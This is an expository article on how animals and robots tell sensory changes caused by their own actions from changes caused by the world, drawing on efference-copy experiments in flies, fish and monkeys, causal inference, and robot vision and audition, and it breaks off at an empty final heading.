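# How AI agents tell the effects of their own actions from changes caused by the world

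## Why an agent must tell its own effects from the world's

In the broad sense, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program. Its actions change what it observes next, but so do other events nearby, and the observation alone does not show what caused the change. The German physiologist Erich von Holst illustrated the problem with a tree branch. Gripping a branch and shaking it stimulates the same receptors in the skin and joints as resting a hand on a branch while the wind shakes it. Von Holst called the stimulation caused by one's own shaking *reafference* and the stimulation caused by the wind *exafference*.

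Both words come from physiology, where afference means signals from the senses to the nervous system and efference means commands from the nervous system to the muscles. Von Holst and his colleague Horst Mittelstaedt set out the idea in 1950, in a passage that Hoffmann (2018) translates. Reflex researchers had asked what movement a given sensation produces. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt asked instead what the nervous system does with the sensations its own commands cause. In *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, Wilkins and Stathis (2023) quote the branch example and remark that AI researchers rarely make the distinction explicit, although planning, stabilising a robot and learning from reward all depend on it.

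*Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) classifies sensory episodes by their causes, as reafference when the animal's own action causes them and exafference when something else does. One sensor can have both kinds of episode, so whole senses, such as sight or the sense of one's own limbs, can't be assigned to one kind. A jellyfish, for example, has small organs that register tilt, and they respond whether its own swimming or a wave tilts it. Very few sensors have only one kind of episode. The exception the paper imagines is a light sensor in an animal that never moves and uses the light only to set its daily rhythm, since nothing the animal does alters the light. A robot's camera registers both kinds of change, and so does a program that reads a shared folder, whose contents change when the program saves a file and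 also when a colleague does.

A sensory change can also have both causes, as when somebody shakes a branch on a windy day. So it helps to define reafference as the part of the change that the agent's own action causes, and exafference as the part that external events or other agents cause.

### What follows an action and what the action brings about

Some notation makes the problem more exact. Write x for what the agent observes at a given moment, a for the action it takes, and x' for what it observes next. Behind x lies the state of the environment, most of which the agent usually cannot see; the unseen part is the hidden state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses a from x. A forward model is a model that predicts x' from x and a. An animal's forward model needs some record of the action as input, and physiologists call that record an efference copy, an internal copy of the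 motor command. (A computer program gets its efference copy for free, because it issued the command.)

P(x'|a) is the probability of observing x' when action a happens to occur, whereas P(x'|do(a)) is the probability of observing x' when something sets the action to a, regardless of what would normally have determined it. Setting an action in this way is called an intervention, and the do() notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use visits to the doctor to show how much the two probabilities can differ. People who go to the doctor are ill far more often than people who do not, so the probability of illness given a visit is high. But sending people to the doctor or keeping them at home does not change whether they are ill, so the probability of illness given do(visit) is the ordinary rate of illness.

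A common source of the gap between what follows an action and what the action causes is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome. In an example from Schulte and Poupart, the confounder is a soccer player's health. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is also unwell. Half of all players are healthy, and so are half of all goalkeepers. A coach who cannot see who is healthy sees close-range shots go in half the time, because only healthy players take them and half of the goalkeepers are unwell. If the coach concludes that any close-range shot has a 50% chance of scoring and orders everyone near the goal to shoot, half of the shooters will be unhealthy and the scoring rate will drop to a quarter.

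If the coach could see the player's health, the gap would disappear, because healthy players near the goal score half the time whether they choose to shoot or are ordered to. Schulte and Poupart prove that, in general, P(x'|a) and P(x'|do(a)) are equal once the learner takes into account everything that directly determines the choice of action. They argue that an agent learning from its own trial and error normally meets this condition, because it has access to what its choices are based on, while an agent learning from recordings of someone else often does not.

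Even perfect knowledge of P(x'|do(a)) does not give an agent the reafference, the part of the change caused by its own action. An agent may know exactly how a branch will move if it shakes the branch on a windy day, but that prediction includes the effect of the wind. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as a set of hidden states together with a model of how they change, partly through the agent's actions and partly through the environment's own dynamics. A model can predict the total change correctly without separating these two contributions. To separate them, the agent has to compare the result of its action with a baseline, most naturally what would have happened if it had done nothing.

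To tell what its action changed on a single occasion, an agent must compare what happened with what would have happened in the same situation under a different action, which is a counterfactual. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example from driving. "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?" is a question about an intervention, while "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" is about a counterfactual. The driver will never observe the answer to the second question, because the drive without hard braking did not happen. The imagined drive must also fit what the known outcome reveals about the conditions. If the car stopped a metre short of the obstacle, the road was probably dry, so the imagined drive must be on a dry road too. Schulte and Poupart call this a hindsight question, and on their analysis an agent cannot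 answer it from conditional probabilities alone, even with unlimited experience of its own. An agent faces the same type of question when it asks how much of a jolt it caused.

### One signal and no label

If an agent pushes a branch in the wind and the branch moves ten centimetres, the hand may have contributed seven and the wind three, or the hand four and the wind six. The agent senses only the total. In symbols, the change x' − x is the sum of a reafferent part, caused by the agent, and an exafferent part, caused by the world. This gives the agent one equation with two unknowns, and its receptors don't label which part of the change it caused. Wilkins and Stathis ask how an agent's forward model could learn to predict the reafferent part alone if the agent only ever experiences the mixture.

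Even treating a change as the sum of the agent's effect and the world's is a simplification. It holds when the world would have done the same thing whatever the agent did, which Wilkins and Stathis list among their assumptions. A hand that grips a branch also stiffens it, so the wind moves it less, and the branch's motion can't be cleanly divided into a part caused by the hand and a part caused by the wind.

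People can learn to reclassify a signal from external to self-caused, which is good evidence that the signal carries no fixed label of its source. *Cross-Modal Calibration of Vestibular Afference for Human Balance* reports an experiment in which people received an artificial signal through their sense of balance. When the signal followed their own swaying, they at first reacted as if something outside had pushed them. After a period of conditioning, they treated it as a consequence of their own movement, and their sway returned to normal. When the signal was unrelated to their swaying, they kept reacting to it as a disturbance even after conditioning. Whether they reclassified the signal depended on its correlation with their own motor activity. When they reclassified it, they were right, since their swaying really did drive the signal. But a nervous system that relies on correlation would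 presumably also treat a signal as self-caused if it merely happened to vary with its movements.

### What goes wrong when an agent confuses them

An agent that can't make this distinction may mistake its own movement for a change in the world. When a robot turns its camera, the whole image changes even though nothing in the room has moved. In people, the clearest examples involve the voice. The auditory cortex normally responds less to a person's own speech as they talk than to a recording of it. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, count more than a dozen studies that find less of this dampening in people with schizophrenia or at high risk of it. They suggest that this may explain why some people attribute sensations they produce themselves to outside agents, as in hearing voices. The studies compare groups of people, so they show an association but not that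 reduced dampening causes these experiences.

Wilkins and Stathis discuss a two-legged robot whose forward model other engineers had trained on a flat floor. The robot successfully used the mismatch between predicted and actual sensation to steady itself on slopes. Wilkins and Stathis object that the model had learned to treat the pull of gravity as an effect of the robot's own steps, so the robot would fail to stabilise on Mars. They concede one could reply that a robot that stays on Earth never needs to make this distinction. Even so, the choice of training floor determined what the robot treated as self-caused.

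An agent without a body can also plan badly if it mistakes the world's effects for its own. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary clinic where patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The doctor gives treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everyone else. Patients on A recover if they are younger than 0.4, and patients on B recover if they are younger than 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is a positive number below 0.4. A is therefore the better treatment. Suppose an agent learns from the clinic's records, which leave out the ages. Nobody on A recovered, because all of them were over 0.8, while a fraction 0.5 − 1.25Δ of those on B did, or 37.5% if Δ is 0.1. The agent credits B with an advantage that came from its patients' youth and prescribes it to everyone. With the same Δ, 30% of patients then recover, where A would have cured 40%.

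An agent that confuses its own effects with the world's can also fail at goals that refer to its own actions. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026), an encyclopedia article on the human experience of controlling events, distinguishes false positives, where people feel they did something they did not do, from false negatives, where people do something but do not feel responsible for it. A household robot could make similar errors when it has to clean a room without disturbing anything else in it. Suppose a child drags a chair to the window while the robot works. If the robot attributes the move to itself, it will drag the chair back, possibly while the child is on it. If it knocks over a vase and attributes that to the child, it will leave the pieces on the floor.

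### Noise to remove, or information to gather

In von Holst and Mittelstaedt's account, the nervous system uses the efference copy to subtract the self-caused part of the sensory signal. What remains, the observed change minus the predicted change, indicates what happened outside. Jékely and colleagues observe that this view treats reafference as a disturbance of perception that animals need special circuits to correct. Some animals seem to avoid the disturbance without any prediction. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* swims by beating tiny hairs, and some of its flow sensors sit at the one point on its head where the water it stirs up stands still. Those cells probably respond to little besides outside currents.

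But agents also move in order to sense. *Escherichia coli* bacteria swim to find out whether a chemical is getting more concentrated. A person runs a finger over a table to feel how rough it is, and *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* notes that the firing of the touch nerves then depends on both the surface and the finger's speed and pressure. Movement also matters because many biological sensors respond strongly to small changes and hardly at all to a constant input. According to *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control*, such sensors reduce what control theory calls observability, the possibility of inferring a system's state from measurements. Without observability, an animal may be unable to control its behaviour stably. By moving, it supplies the changes its sensors need. Haggard also objects to treating self-caused sensation as something to cancel, since the sensation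 can be the reason for the action, as when someone cooks a soufflé in order to taste it.

Sponges pump water through their bodies to feed, and cells near the outlet appear to monitor the current. A drop in the flow is a sign of clogging, and the sponge contracts to expel the waste. The obstruction shows up as a change in the flow that the sponge's own pumping produces.

A finger stroking a table shows the problem with simply subtracting predicted sensation from actual sensation. The same stroke feels different on glass and on sandpaper. Both sensations are reafferent, since neither would occur without the stroke, but the difference between them is what the person wanted to find out. Someone who already knew the surface could predict the feeling and ignore it. Someone who did not would find the texture in the residual, along with any outside event, such as a knock on the table. The residual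 therefore contains more than exafference, because it also includes effects the agent caused but failed to predict. An agent can also predict things it does not cause, such as gravity, which is why Wilkins and Stathis distrust the shortcut of counting whatever an agent can predict as its own effect.

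## Predicting an action's effect and subtracting it

A comparator subtracts predicted sensation from actual sensation and attributes the remainder to the world. When the agent issues a command, say to turn left by 10 degrees, an efference copy of the command goes to a forward model, which predicts how the turn should change the sensor's readings. The agent makes the turn, takes a new reading and subtracts the predicted change from the observed one. If x and x′ are the readings before and after the turn, a is the command and f(x, a) is the predicted change, the residual is r = (x′ − x) − f(x, a).

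The forward model matters because a command and an observation are different kinds of quantity, so a motor voltage can't be subtracted from a picture. According to Schröder-Schetelig, Manoonpong and Wörgötter (2010), in *Using efference copy and a forward internal model for adaptive biped walking*, the psychologist Richard Held made this point in 1961 and proposed a stage that turns the copy of the command into an expected sensation before any comparison.

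Suppose the agent is a wheeled robot with a fixed camera pointing at a lamp. If the robot turns 10 degrees to the left, a stationary lamp should slide 10 degrees to the right in the image, but the robot sees it slide only 7. The residual is 3 degrees to the left, and a comparator would attribute it to the world, as if somebody had moved the lamp during the turn. But perhaps a wheel slipped, so the robot turned only 7 degrees and the lamp never moved. Or the tyres may be worn, so that every command for 10 degrees now produces 7 and the forward model is out of date. All three explanations give the same residual, so the subtraction alone can't tell them apart. Other measurements could help, since a moving lamp shifts only its own patch of the image while a short turn affects the whole room, and a gyroscope could measure the turn directly.

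### Flies and fish that turned in circles

The comparator was first proposed to solve a puzzle about a reflex. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("The Reafference Principle"), discussed a hoverfly walking inside a cylinder of vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned with it. This reflex, the optomotor response, keeps an insect on course by turning it in the direction the scene moves. But the fly could also turn freely while the cylinder stood still. Each turn swept the stripes across its eyes much as a rotating cylinder would, so the reflex should have immediately turned it back.

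Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested whether the fly switches the reflex off whenever it moves of its own accord. They twisted the fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal motion the fly saw. With the reflex off, the reversal should have made little difference, but once the fly started to turn in either direction, it kept circling.

Their explanation was that the fly expects a particular visual change and cancels only that. If it turns left by 10 degrees with its head in the normal position, the scene moves 10 degrees to the right, as the efference copy predicts, and the reflex receives a residual of zero. With the head upside down, the same turn makes the scene seem to move 10 degrees to the left, and subtracting the prediction leaves 20 degrees to the left. The reflex then turns the fly further left, the scene seems to move left again, and the cycle repeats.

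In the same year the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry published a similar experiment on a pufferfish, described in *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020). Sperry rotated one of the fish's eyes by 180 degrees and covered the other, and the fish swam in circles. He then removed parts of its nervous system to see which ones the circling depended on. The fish kept circling after he destroyed the balance organs, the forebrain or the cerebellum, but stopped when he destroyed the part of the midbrain that received signals from the rotated eye. Sperry inferred that visual signals meet a motor signal there, which he called a corollary discharge. Fukutomi and Carlson use that term for any signal from the motor system that affects how the brain handles sensation, and use "efference copy" only for the kind that cancels a predicted sensation.

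### Does circling prove that there is a copy?

In 1951 Mittelstaedt himself pointed out that the fly's behaviour could instead arise from an ordinary reflex with the animal's own turning activity added to it. Heisenberg and Wolf revived the objection in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (1979), arguing that circling is what one would expect from a feedback loop with its sign reversed.

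A little algebra shows why. Let u be the speed at which the fly's own activity would turn it if there were no reflex, ω the speed at which it actually turns, and g the strength of the reflex. When the scene is still, the image moves at −ω, so the reflex contributes −gω. Then ω = u − gω, which gives ω = u/(1 + g). If g is 4, the fly turns at a fifth of the speed it would otherwise reach. The reflex slows the turn without preventing it, and a stronger command makes up the difference. With the head reversed, the reflex contributes +gω. If g is greater than 1, any turning then produces even more turning, and the fly circles as fast as its muscles allow. Neither case involves a prediction.

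The two accounts do differ about what happens in an intact animal during a voluntary turn. If there is no copy, the reflex is still pulling against the turn, and altering the image should alter the pull. Heisenberg and Wolf tested this on fruit flies. They glued a fly to an instrument that measured how hard it was trying to turn, and used the measurement to rotate a scene around it, so the fly saw the effects of turning while staying in place. Occasionally the fly gave a brisk twist lasting about half a second, which moved the scene by roughly 30 degrees. The twist kept its shape when the experimenters froze the scene for 200 milliseconds during it, and also when they doubled the scene's movement. But when they moved the scene in the opposite direction to the one the twist should have produced, the fly usually responded strongly and turned the scene back.

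This counts against the simple reflex, since freezing the scene should have removed the drag and doubling the scene's movement should have increased it. It also fits poorly with exact subtraction, because a fly that predicted a shift of 30 degrees and saw none, or saw 60, would be left with a residual of 30 degrees and ought to react. Heisenberg and Wolf suggest instead that the copy suppresses the response to motion in the expected direction, whatever its size. An exact prediction would be hard for the fly, because the strength of the visual stimulus depends on the surroundings as well as on the turn. The averaged recordings they show for these tests come from one fly, with a single stripe as the scene.

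*Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1988) reported a later experiment with more flies and a more direct comparison. Flies steered the scene while the experimenters added a slow back-and-forth rotation. Heisenberg and Wolf recorded the resulting image motion and replayed it to the same flies with the steering disconnected. The flies' turning response to the replayed motion was 50% smaller with one pattern and 65% smaller with another. Heisenberg and Wolf calculated that the difference should have been no more than about 5% if the flies' own activity simply added to a reflex. The flies needed less than a tenth of a second to distinguish motion they controlled from motion they did not.

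Fruit flies therefore process the two kinds of motion differently, but house flies may not. In similar experiments on house flies, Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio found no sign of the distinction, and a reflex plus random turning explained the flies' behavior. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's hoverfly could have worked either way.

### Removing the movement and keeping the command

The replay experiment shows that a fly's response depends on whether it is in control, but it doesn't show how the fly knows. When an animal moves, its motor commands could alter how it processes what it sees, and so could sensations from its muscles, skin and balance organs. Fukutomi and Carlson explain how to separate the two. If an experimenter moves the animal's eye, there is sensory feedback without a command. If the experimenter paralyses the eye muscles and the animal keeps issuing commands, there is a command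 without feedback. A change in sensory processing that persists under paralysis must come from inside the nervous system.

The test does not always support an efference copy. Some visual neurons in the crayfish stop responding to moving objects while the animal moves its eyes, which suggests a copy. But they also stop responding when an experimenter moves the eyes, so sensory feedback is enough to explain it. In crickets, the evidence does support a copy. A male cricket sings by rubbing its wings together, at more than 100 decibels, and its ears are on its front legs. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig cut the nerves to and from the body, sparing those from the ears, and recorded the song commands that the nervous system still produced. The cricket's hearing neurons received inhibition in time with these commands, even though the wings made no sound. Poulet and Hedwig later traced the inhibition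 to a particular neuron. Activating it dampened the hearing neurons, and inactivating it during song removed the dampening.

### Why a fish subtracts its own pulse

The cricket uses an internal copy of its command to make its hearing less sensitive when its own chirp arrives, rather than to subtract a predicted sound. This also makes any other sound arriving at those moments harder to hear. Suppression requires knowing only when the self-caused signal will come. Subtraction also requires knowing what the signal will be, but it preserves whatever else the sensor picks up. Suppose an animal's own action adds 50 units to a sensor's reading and a nearby prey animal adds 2. Complete suppression gives 0 and the prey goes undetected, while accurate subtraction gives 2. The prediction has to be very accurate, because an error of 5% is 2.5 units, which is more than the prey's signal.

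African fish called mormyrids do both. They emit brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail, and Fukutomi and Carlson describe how the brain uses the pulse command differently in three sensory pathways. In the pathway that detects other fish's pulses, the fish's own pulse interferes, so the command blocks responses for a short time after each pulse. In the pathway that senses nearby objects by how they distort the fish's own pulse, the fish needs the signal it causes, so the command boosts responses that arrive about 6 to 11 milliseconds after it.

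The remaining pathway detects the faint, slowly changing electric fields of prey. Each pulse sets its receptors ringing for 100 milliseconds or more. If the fish blocked the pathway for that long after every pulse, then at 10 pulses a second it would never sense prey at all, and a hunting fish may emit 60. (Another group of electric fish, the pulse gymnotiforms, does without a corollary discharge to its early sensory centres. According to *Timing Actions to Avoid Refractoriness*, these fish instead adapt their own actions to the range in which their sensory filter responds best.)

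The neuroscientist Curtis Bell discovered how mormyrids cancel the sensation of their own electric pulses. He paralysed a fish with curare, which silenced its electric organ but left its brain issuing pulse commands that he could record near the tail. At first, a command alone had no effect on the cell he was monitoring in the fish's hindbrain. He then delivered an artificial electric pulse with each command, and the cell responded with a pause followed by a burst of firing. Over several minutes of pairing, this response shrank greatly. When he switched the artificial pulse off, the cell responded to the command alone with roughly the inverse of its original response, a burst followed by a pause. The fish had learned a "negative image" of the sensation that followed its command, and this image had been cancelling the response to the pulse. It faded as the fish went on issuing commands that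 produced no pulse.

A simplified version of the mechanism is short enough to write down. Let s(t) be the response that the pulse evokes at time t after the command. Thousands of small neurons, called granule cells, also respond to the command. Write g₁(t), g₂(t) and so on for their activity, which peaks at different times. The receiving cell adds everything up:

y(t) = s(t) + w₁g₁(t) + w₂g₂(t) + …

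The weights w are the connection strengths, and they change by an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens an input that is active when the receiving cell fires. If the cell fires too much 30 milliseconds after each command, the inputs active around that time grow weaker, and if it fires too little, they recover. The changes stop once the cell's response is flat, and by then the weighted inputs add up to −s(t), the negative image. A passing prey animal has little effect on the weights because its signals aren't timed to the fish's commands.

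Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019), in *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, measured how well the cancellation works. They also paralysed the fish and mimicked its pulse, but they set the pulse rate by stimulating the command pathway. After 10 to 20 minutes of pairing at 10 pulses a second, the remaining response had a median of 34% of its original power. Tired receptors did not cause this reduction, because the response to the artificial pulse without a command had not shrunk.

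Dempsey and colleagues then tested pulse rates the fish had not practised. Longtin (2019) explains in *Learning to generalize* that a fish emits a few pulses a second at rest and far more when it hunts, so a negative image that worked only at the resting rate would fail during hunting, when the fish needs it most.

| Pulses per second in the test | Power left after practice at 10 per second only | Power left after practice at all three rates |
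|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 36% |
| 40 | 48% | 49% |
| 60 | 63% | 61% |

Fish that had practised only at the low rate did as well as fish that had practised at every rate. Dempsey and colleagues' first computer model of the circuit cancelled the pulse better than the real cells did at 10 per second, the rate on which they had trained it, but it overshot badly at 60 per second because it had fitted the practice conditions too closely. The model came closer to the fish when they made its connection strengths decay towards a baseline with a time constant of 10 seconds instead of 1,000, which stopped them from adapting to every detail. The rest of the explanation seems to lie in the granule cells, whose responses to rapid commands build up less in a real fish than they did in the model.

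### What the residual contains

Even a well-practised fish leaves a third of its own signal uncancelled, so its residual, like that of a finger on an unfamiliar surface, is not pure exafference. Where the agent's effect and the world's simply add, the residual breaks down as follows:

residual = exafference + (actual reafference − predicted reafference)

The term in brackets is the forward model's error. A comparator that attributes the whole residual to the world treats this error as zero. In the example of the robot and the lamp, the error was zero if somebody moved the lamp and 3 degrees if the tyres had worn down.

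Learning reduces the error but creates another problem, because the fish's negative image comes to include anything that reliably follows the command. If a rock sat beside the fish for long enough, the prediction would presumably come to include the rock's regular effect on the signal, and the fish would stop sensing it. A fish that learned more slowly would sense the rock for longer, but it would also take longer to adjust when its own pulse changed, and until then it would mistake the change for an outside event. No learning speed avoids both mistakes, because the fish learns only from what follows its commands. To find out what the commands cause, it would need to compare this with something else, such as what happens when it does nothing.

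The same problem affects RunBot, the two-legged robot from the previous section that Schröder-Schetelig and colleagues built on, whose forward model absorbed the pull of gravity. RunBot is 23 centimetres tall at the hip and walks in a circle, attached to a boom that keeps it from falling sideways. It carries a movable weight on top, which has to lean forward when the robot climbs. An accelerometer measures the robot's acceleration, but the jolts of its own steps dominate the signal, so the raw readings can't be used to detect a slope.

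The engineers therefore trained a small neural network to predict the accelerometer's next reading from efference copies of the eight motor signals and the angles of the four leg joints. The copies were less useful than the joint angles. The prediction error was 0.0047 with the copies alone, 0.0017 with the joint angles alone and 0.0011 with both. The motor signals only switch on and off, while the body's movement between switches is much smoother. All the training data came from ten walks on a level floor with the weight in one fixed position.

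On a slope, the robot slows down more than the network predicts. The controller multiplies this difference, the residual, by an adjustable gain, adds it up over time and leans the weight forward by the accumulated amount until the residual settles around zero. On a track that steepened gradually to 3.7 degrees, RunBot fell in all 20 attempts with the controller off and reached the end in 90% of attempts at the best gain. On a track that steepened to 4.7 degrees, it fell every time with the controller off and reached the end in 45% of attempts at a moderate gain.

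The residual that Schröder-Schetelig and colleagues call exafference reflects the robot's own posture as well as the slope, because the lean of the weight also affects the acceleration and the network receives no information about the lean. It therefore isn't strictly exafference, but the engineers designed it this way deliberately. If the network had learned to predict level walking for every position of the weight, the residual on a level floor would have been near zero whatever the position, and nothing would have brought the weight back upright. They wanted the robot to restore the sensation of ordinary level walking, whether a deviation came from the ground or from the robot's own lean.

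The slope of the training ground matters a great deal for working out what the robot caused. If the engineers had trained the network on a 3-degree ramp, the prediction would have included the ramp's drag, and the robot would have registered a push from behind on level ground.

The prediction can also fail outside its training conditions without any obvious sign. At the highest gain on the steeper track, the weight sometimes swung fully forward and stayed there, even on the level floor. Schröder-Schetelig and colleagues think the network had entered a range it had not been trained on. Leaning fully forward happens to be the best posture for climbing, so RunBot reached the end slightly more often than at the moderate gain, although its predictions were wrong. On a downhill slope, the same posture would have tipped it over.

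## Keeping perception steady while moving

People move their eyes about three times a second, in quick jumps called saccades. Each saccade sweeps the image of the room across the retina, yet the room appears to stay still. If a person closes one eye and presses gently on the side of the other through the lid, the open eye also turns and the image slides across the retina, but the room appears to jump.

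*Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect* describes an explanation that the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century, in which the brain subtracts an internal reference signal from the motion on the retina. Physiologists now call this signal an efference copy, and the subtraction is a comparator. When the eye muscles turn the eye, the brain uses the command to predict how the image will shift, and subtracting the prediction leaves zero. If a finger pushes the eye 2 degrees to the right, the image shifts 2 degrees to the left. The eye muscles received no new command, so the predicted shift is zero and the person sees the room jump 2 degrees to the left.

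When a person presses on their eye, their brain commands the finger and they know they are pressing, yet the scene still appears to jump. The visual system must therefore predict from commands to the eye muscles, rather than from every motor command or from the person's general knowledge of what they are doing. The jump is reafference, because the person caused it, but the comparator passes it on as if it were exafference.

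The brain could also use sensations from the eye muscles to work out where the eye points. *Passive eye movements induced by electromagnetic force (EMF) in rats* describes a century of dispute over which signal the brain uses. People notice when something displaces their eyes in darkness, which suggests that they sense the eye's position. But monkeys still pointed accurately after surgeons cut the nerves thought to carry that sensation. According to *Integration of Retinal and Extraretinal Information across Eye Movements*, most evidence favours the copy of the command for a single saccade. The compensation may not be very precise, since people often fail to notice an object that shifts during a saccade. The world may seem steady partly because people overlook small mismatches.

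### Turning one's own head

The balance organs of the inner ear sense head rotation, and the nerve fibres leaving them respond the same way whether an animal turns its own head or something else turns it. According to *Neural substrates of perception in the vestibular thalamus during natural self-motion*, the responses differ at the next stage, in the vestibular nuclei of the brainstem.

In 2004 neuroscientists at McGill University published experiments on 52 of these brainstem neurons in monkeys. They produced passive movement by fixing the monkey's head to a chair and rotating the chair. On average, each extra degree per second of rotation changed a neuron's firing by about half a spike per second. They produced active movement by releasing the head and letting the monkey turn towards a light or a piece of food. The neurons' sensitivity to head movement then fell by an average of 66%.

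The drop could have come from the command to the neck muscles, from sensations in the neck, or from both. To find out, the experimenters made the command and the sensations disagree. First they held the head still while the monkey tried to turn it, and measured the force of the neck against the restraint. The neurons fired at their resting rate, so the command alone did not inhibit them. Then the experimenters rotated the body beneath a stationary head, which stretched the neck, while the monkey again tried to turn its head. The firing rate still did not change. Finally they rotated the head and body together while the monkey tried to turn its head. The neurons were about as sensitive to the rotation as when the monkey was relaxed (0.58 against 0.59 spikes per second for each degree per second). In all three tests, the sensations from the neck differed from those that the commanded head turn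 would have produced.

Next, the monkey turned its head freely while the chair rotated the opposite way at a matching speed. The neck bent as the monkey intended, but the head hardly moved relative to the room. All eight neurons tested this way dropped below their resting rate. The cancelling signal was still present even though the balance signal had largely disappeared, much as Curtis Bell's electric fish kept producing a negative image after he switched off the artificial pulse. One neuron had a sensitivity of 1.1 in passive movement and 0.24 in active movement, so its cancelling signal should have had a strength of 0.86, which is what the experimenters measured.

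The brain therefore seems to cancel the balance signal only when the sensation from the neck matches what the command should have produced. If something blocks the head, the cancellation stops and the neurons respond fully to outside rotation. It is unclear whether the brain computes the expected neck sensation from the command alone or also uses the knowledge that the head is fixed, which the monkey presumably has.

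The same laboratory had earlier let a monkey turn its whole body with a steering wheel. The neurons responded to the rotation even though the monkey was controlling it. The monkey had sent the command to its hand, as a person does when pressing on an eye with a finger.

### Taking the camera's motion out of the picture

A robot with a moving camera has the same problem as the eye, and geometry solves part of it exactly. Let X be a point's distance to the right of the line the camera points along, Z its depth (distance ahead of the camera), and f the camera's focal length in pixels. The point then appears u = fX/Z pixels to the right of the image's centre.

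If the camera turns right by an angle θ, the point's new coordinates are X cos θ − Z sin θ and X sin θ + Z cos θ. Dividing both by Z gives its new position in the image:

u′ = f (x cos θ − sin θ) / (x sin θ + cos θ), where x = X/Z = u/f

When a camera rotates, a point's new position in the image depends only on its old position and the angle, so software can undo the rotation for every pixel without knowing how far away anything is. But if the camera moves a distance t to the right, the point shifts by −ft/Z, where f is the focal length and Z is the point's depth. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a sideways movement of 10 centimetres, an object 1 metre away shifts by 50 pixels and one 10 metres away by only 5. A turn of 2 degrees shifts anything at the centre of the image by about 17 pixels, whatever its distance.

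*Artificial Microsaccade Compensation* (2025) applies this to a flapping-wing robot whose wings beat about 12 times a second and shake its camera. The software estimates and removes only the rotation, because correcting for translation would require estimating depth, and a wrong estimate would distort the picture. *Autonomous FPV Flight with Translational Optical Flow and Uncertainty Mask* (2026) also removes rotation, but for a drone that has to avoid obstacles. The remaining image motion includes the part caused by the drone's forward flight, which the drone needs because nearby obstacles shift more in the image than distant ones.

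To find moving objects, a system has to remove the effect of translation too. *DynOSeg* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with estimates of each pixel's depth and of the camera's movement between two video frames. It uses these to compute how each pixel would shift if nothing in the scene moved. It then subtracts this predicted shift from the measured one, known as optical flow, and takes the length of the difference as the residual. A neural network combines the residual with the depth and the image to outline whatever moved.

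Han and colleagues tested how much the subtraction helps by training one version of the network on raw optical flow and another on the residual. They scored the outlines out of 100 for overlap with the true object and accuracy of the edges. The residual raised the score from 86.0 to 90.1 on a general set of videos and from 63.6 to 73.0 on driving videos, where the camera moves a lot. But when they replaced the depth estimates with ones made separately for each frame, whose scale did not match the estimated camera movement, the scores fell to 78.6 and 63.3, below those for raw optical flow. Subtracting a poor prediction can therefore be worse than subtracting nothing, although the comparison slightly favours raw flow, because that version still received the better depth estimates as a separate input.

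Even with good estimates, the residual is an imperfect sign of movement. *Know-Your-Scene (KYS)-SLAM* (2026) notes that errors in flow and depth leave a residual on stationary surfaces, so a single cutoff flags some of these surfaces and misses slow objects. An object coming straight at the camera is also hard to detect because it may barely move in the image. *Image Frame Dynamic Object Segmentation and Ego Motion Estimation* (2026) therefore adds radar and checks whether each point's distance changed as expected from the camera's own movement.

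In its default setup, DynOSeg has no efference copy. Another program estimates the camera's movement from the video, so the system can work on footage from a camera whose commands nobody recorded. The drawback is that a system that infers its own motion from what it sees needs something in view that it can rely on to stand still. Without that, it may make the same mistake as a train passenger who can see only the train on the next track and feels that their own train is leaving when the other one pulls out.

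### Hearing over one's own footsteps

A walking robot's microphone picks up both outside sounds and the robot's own footsteps, rattling joints and motors. The recording is y = s + n, where s is the outside sound and n is the robot's own noise, so there is again one equation with two unknowns. Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition*, solve it by teaching a neural network what each part usually sounds like.

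Their system learns to filter out the robot's own noise without using motor commands. The robot records sound while walking around the place where it will work. Its own noise recurs throughout the recording while outside sounds come and go, so the clips that most resemble the recording as a whole are probably mostly its own noise. Software picks out these clips, mixes them with sounds from a large library, and trains a network to recover the library sound from each mixture.

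Shoda and colleagues tried this on a two-legged robot, the Unitree G1, and a four-legged one, the Go1. They mixed robot noise with outside sounds by computer, then used a separate program to classify the outside sound as one of 52 kinds. When the robot's noise was ten times as powerful as the outside sound, cleaning the recording raised the program's accuracy from 23% to 43% on the two-legged robot and from 11% to 34% on the four-legged one. When the two were equally powerful, accuracy rose from 56% to 76% on the two-legged robot and from 48% to 71% on the four-legged one. They also played 14 sounds through a loudspeaker while the four-legged robot walked, and cleaning raised the number classified correctly from 6 (43%) to 10 (71%).

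They also tested a simpler method, originally designed to use motor data, that represents the robot's noise as a set of harmonics. Although they gave it the true pitch of the noise, the program was never more accurate than with no cleaning. Knowing the pitch of a robot's noise does not help much if the method can't reconstruct the complicated outside sounds that overlap with it.

The new system's weakness is that it assumes recurring sounds come from the robot. When few clips contained only robot noise and one outside sound kept recurring, the software became worse at selecting the right clips. It would presumably treat the hum of a ventilation fan heard throughout the building as robot noise. Shoda and colleagues recommend recording at many times and places, which would make any one outside sound recur less often.

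### The probability that a sensation is self-caused

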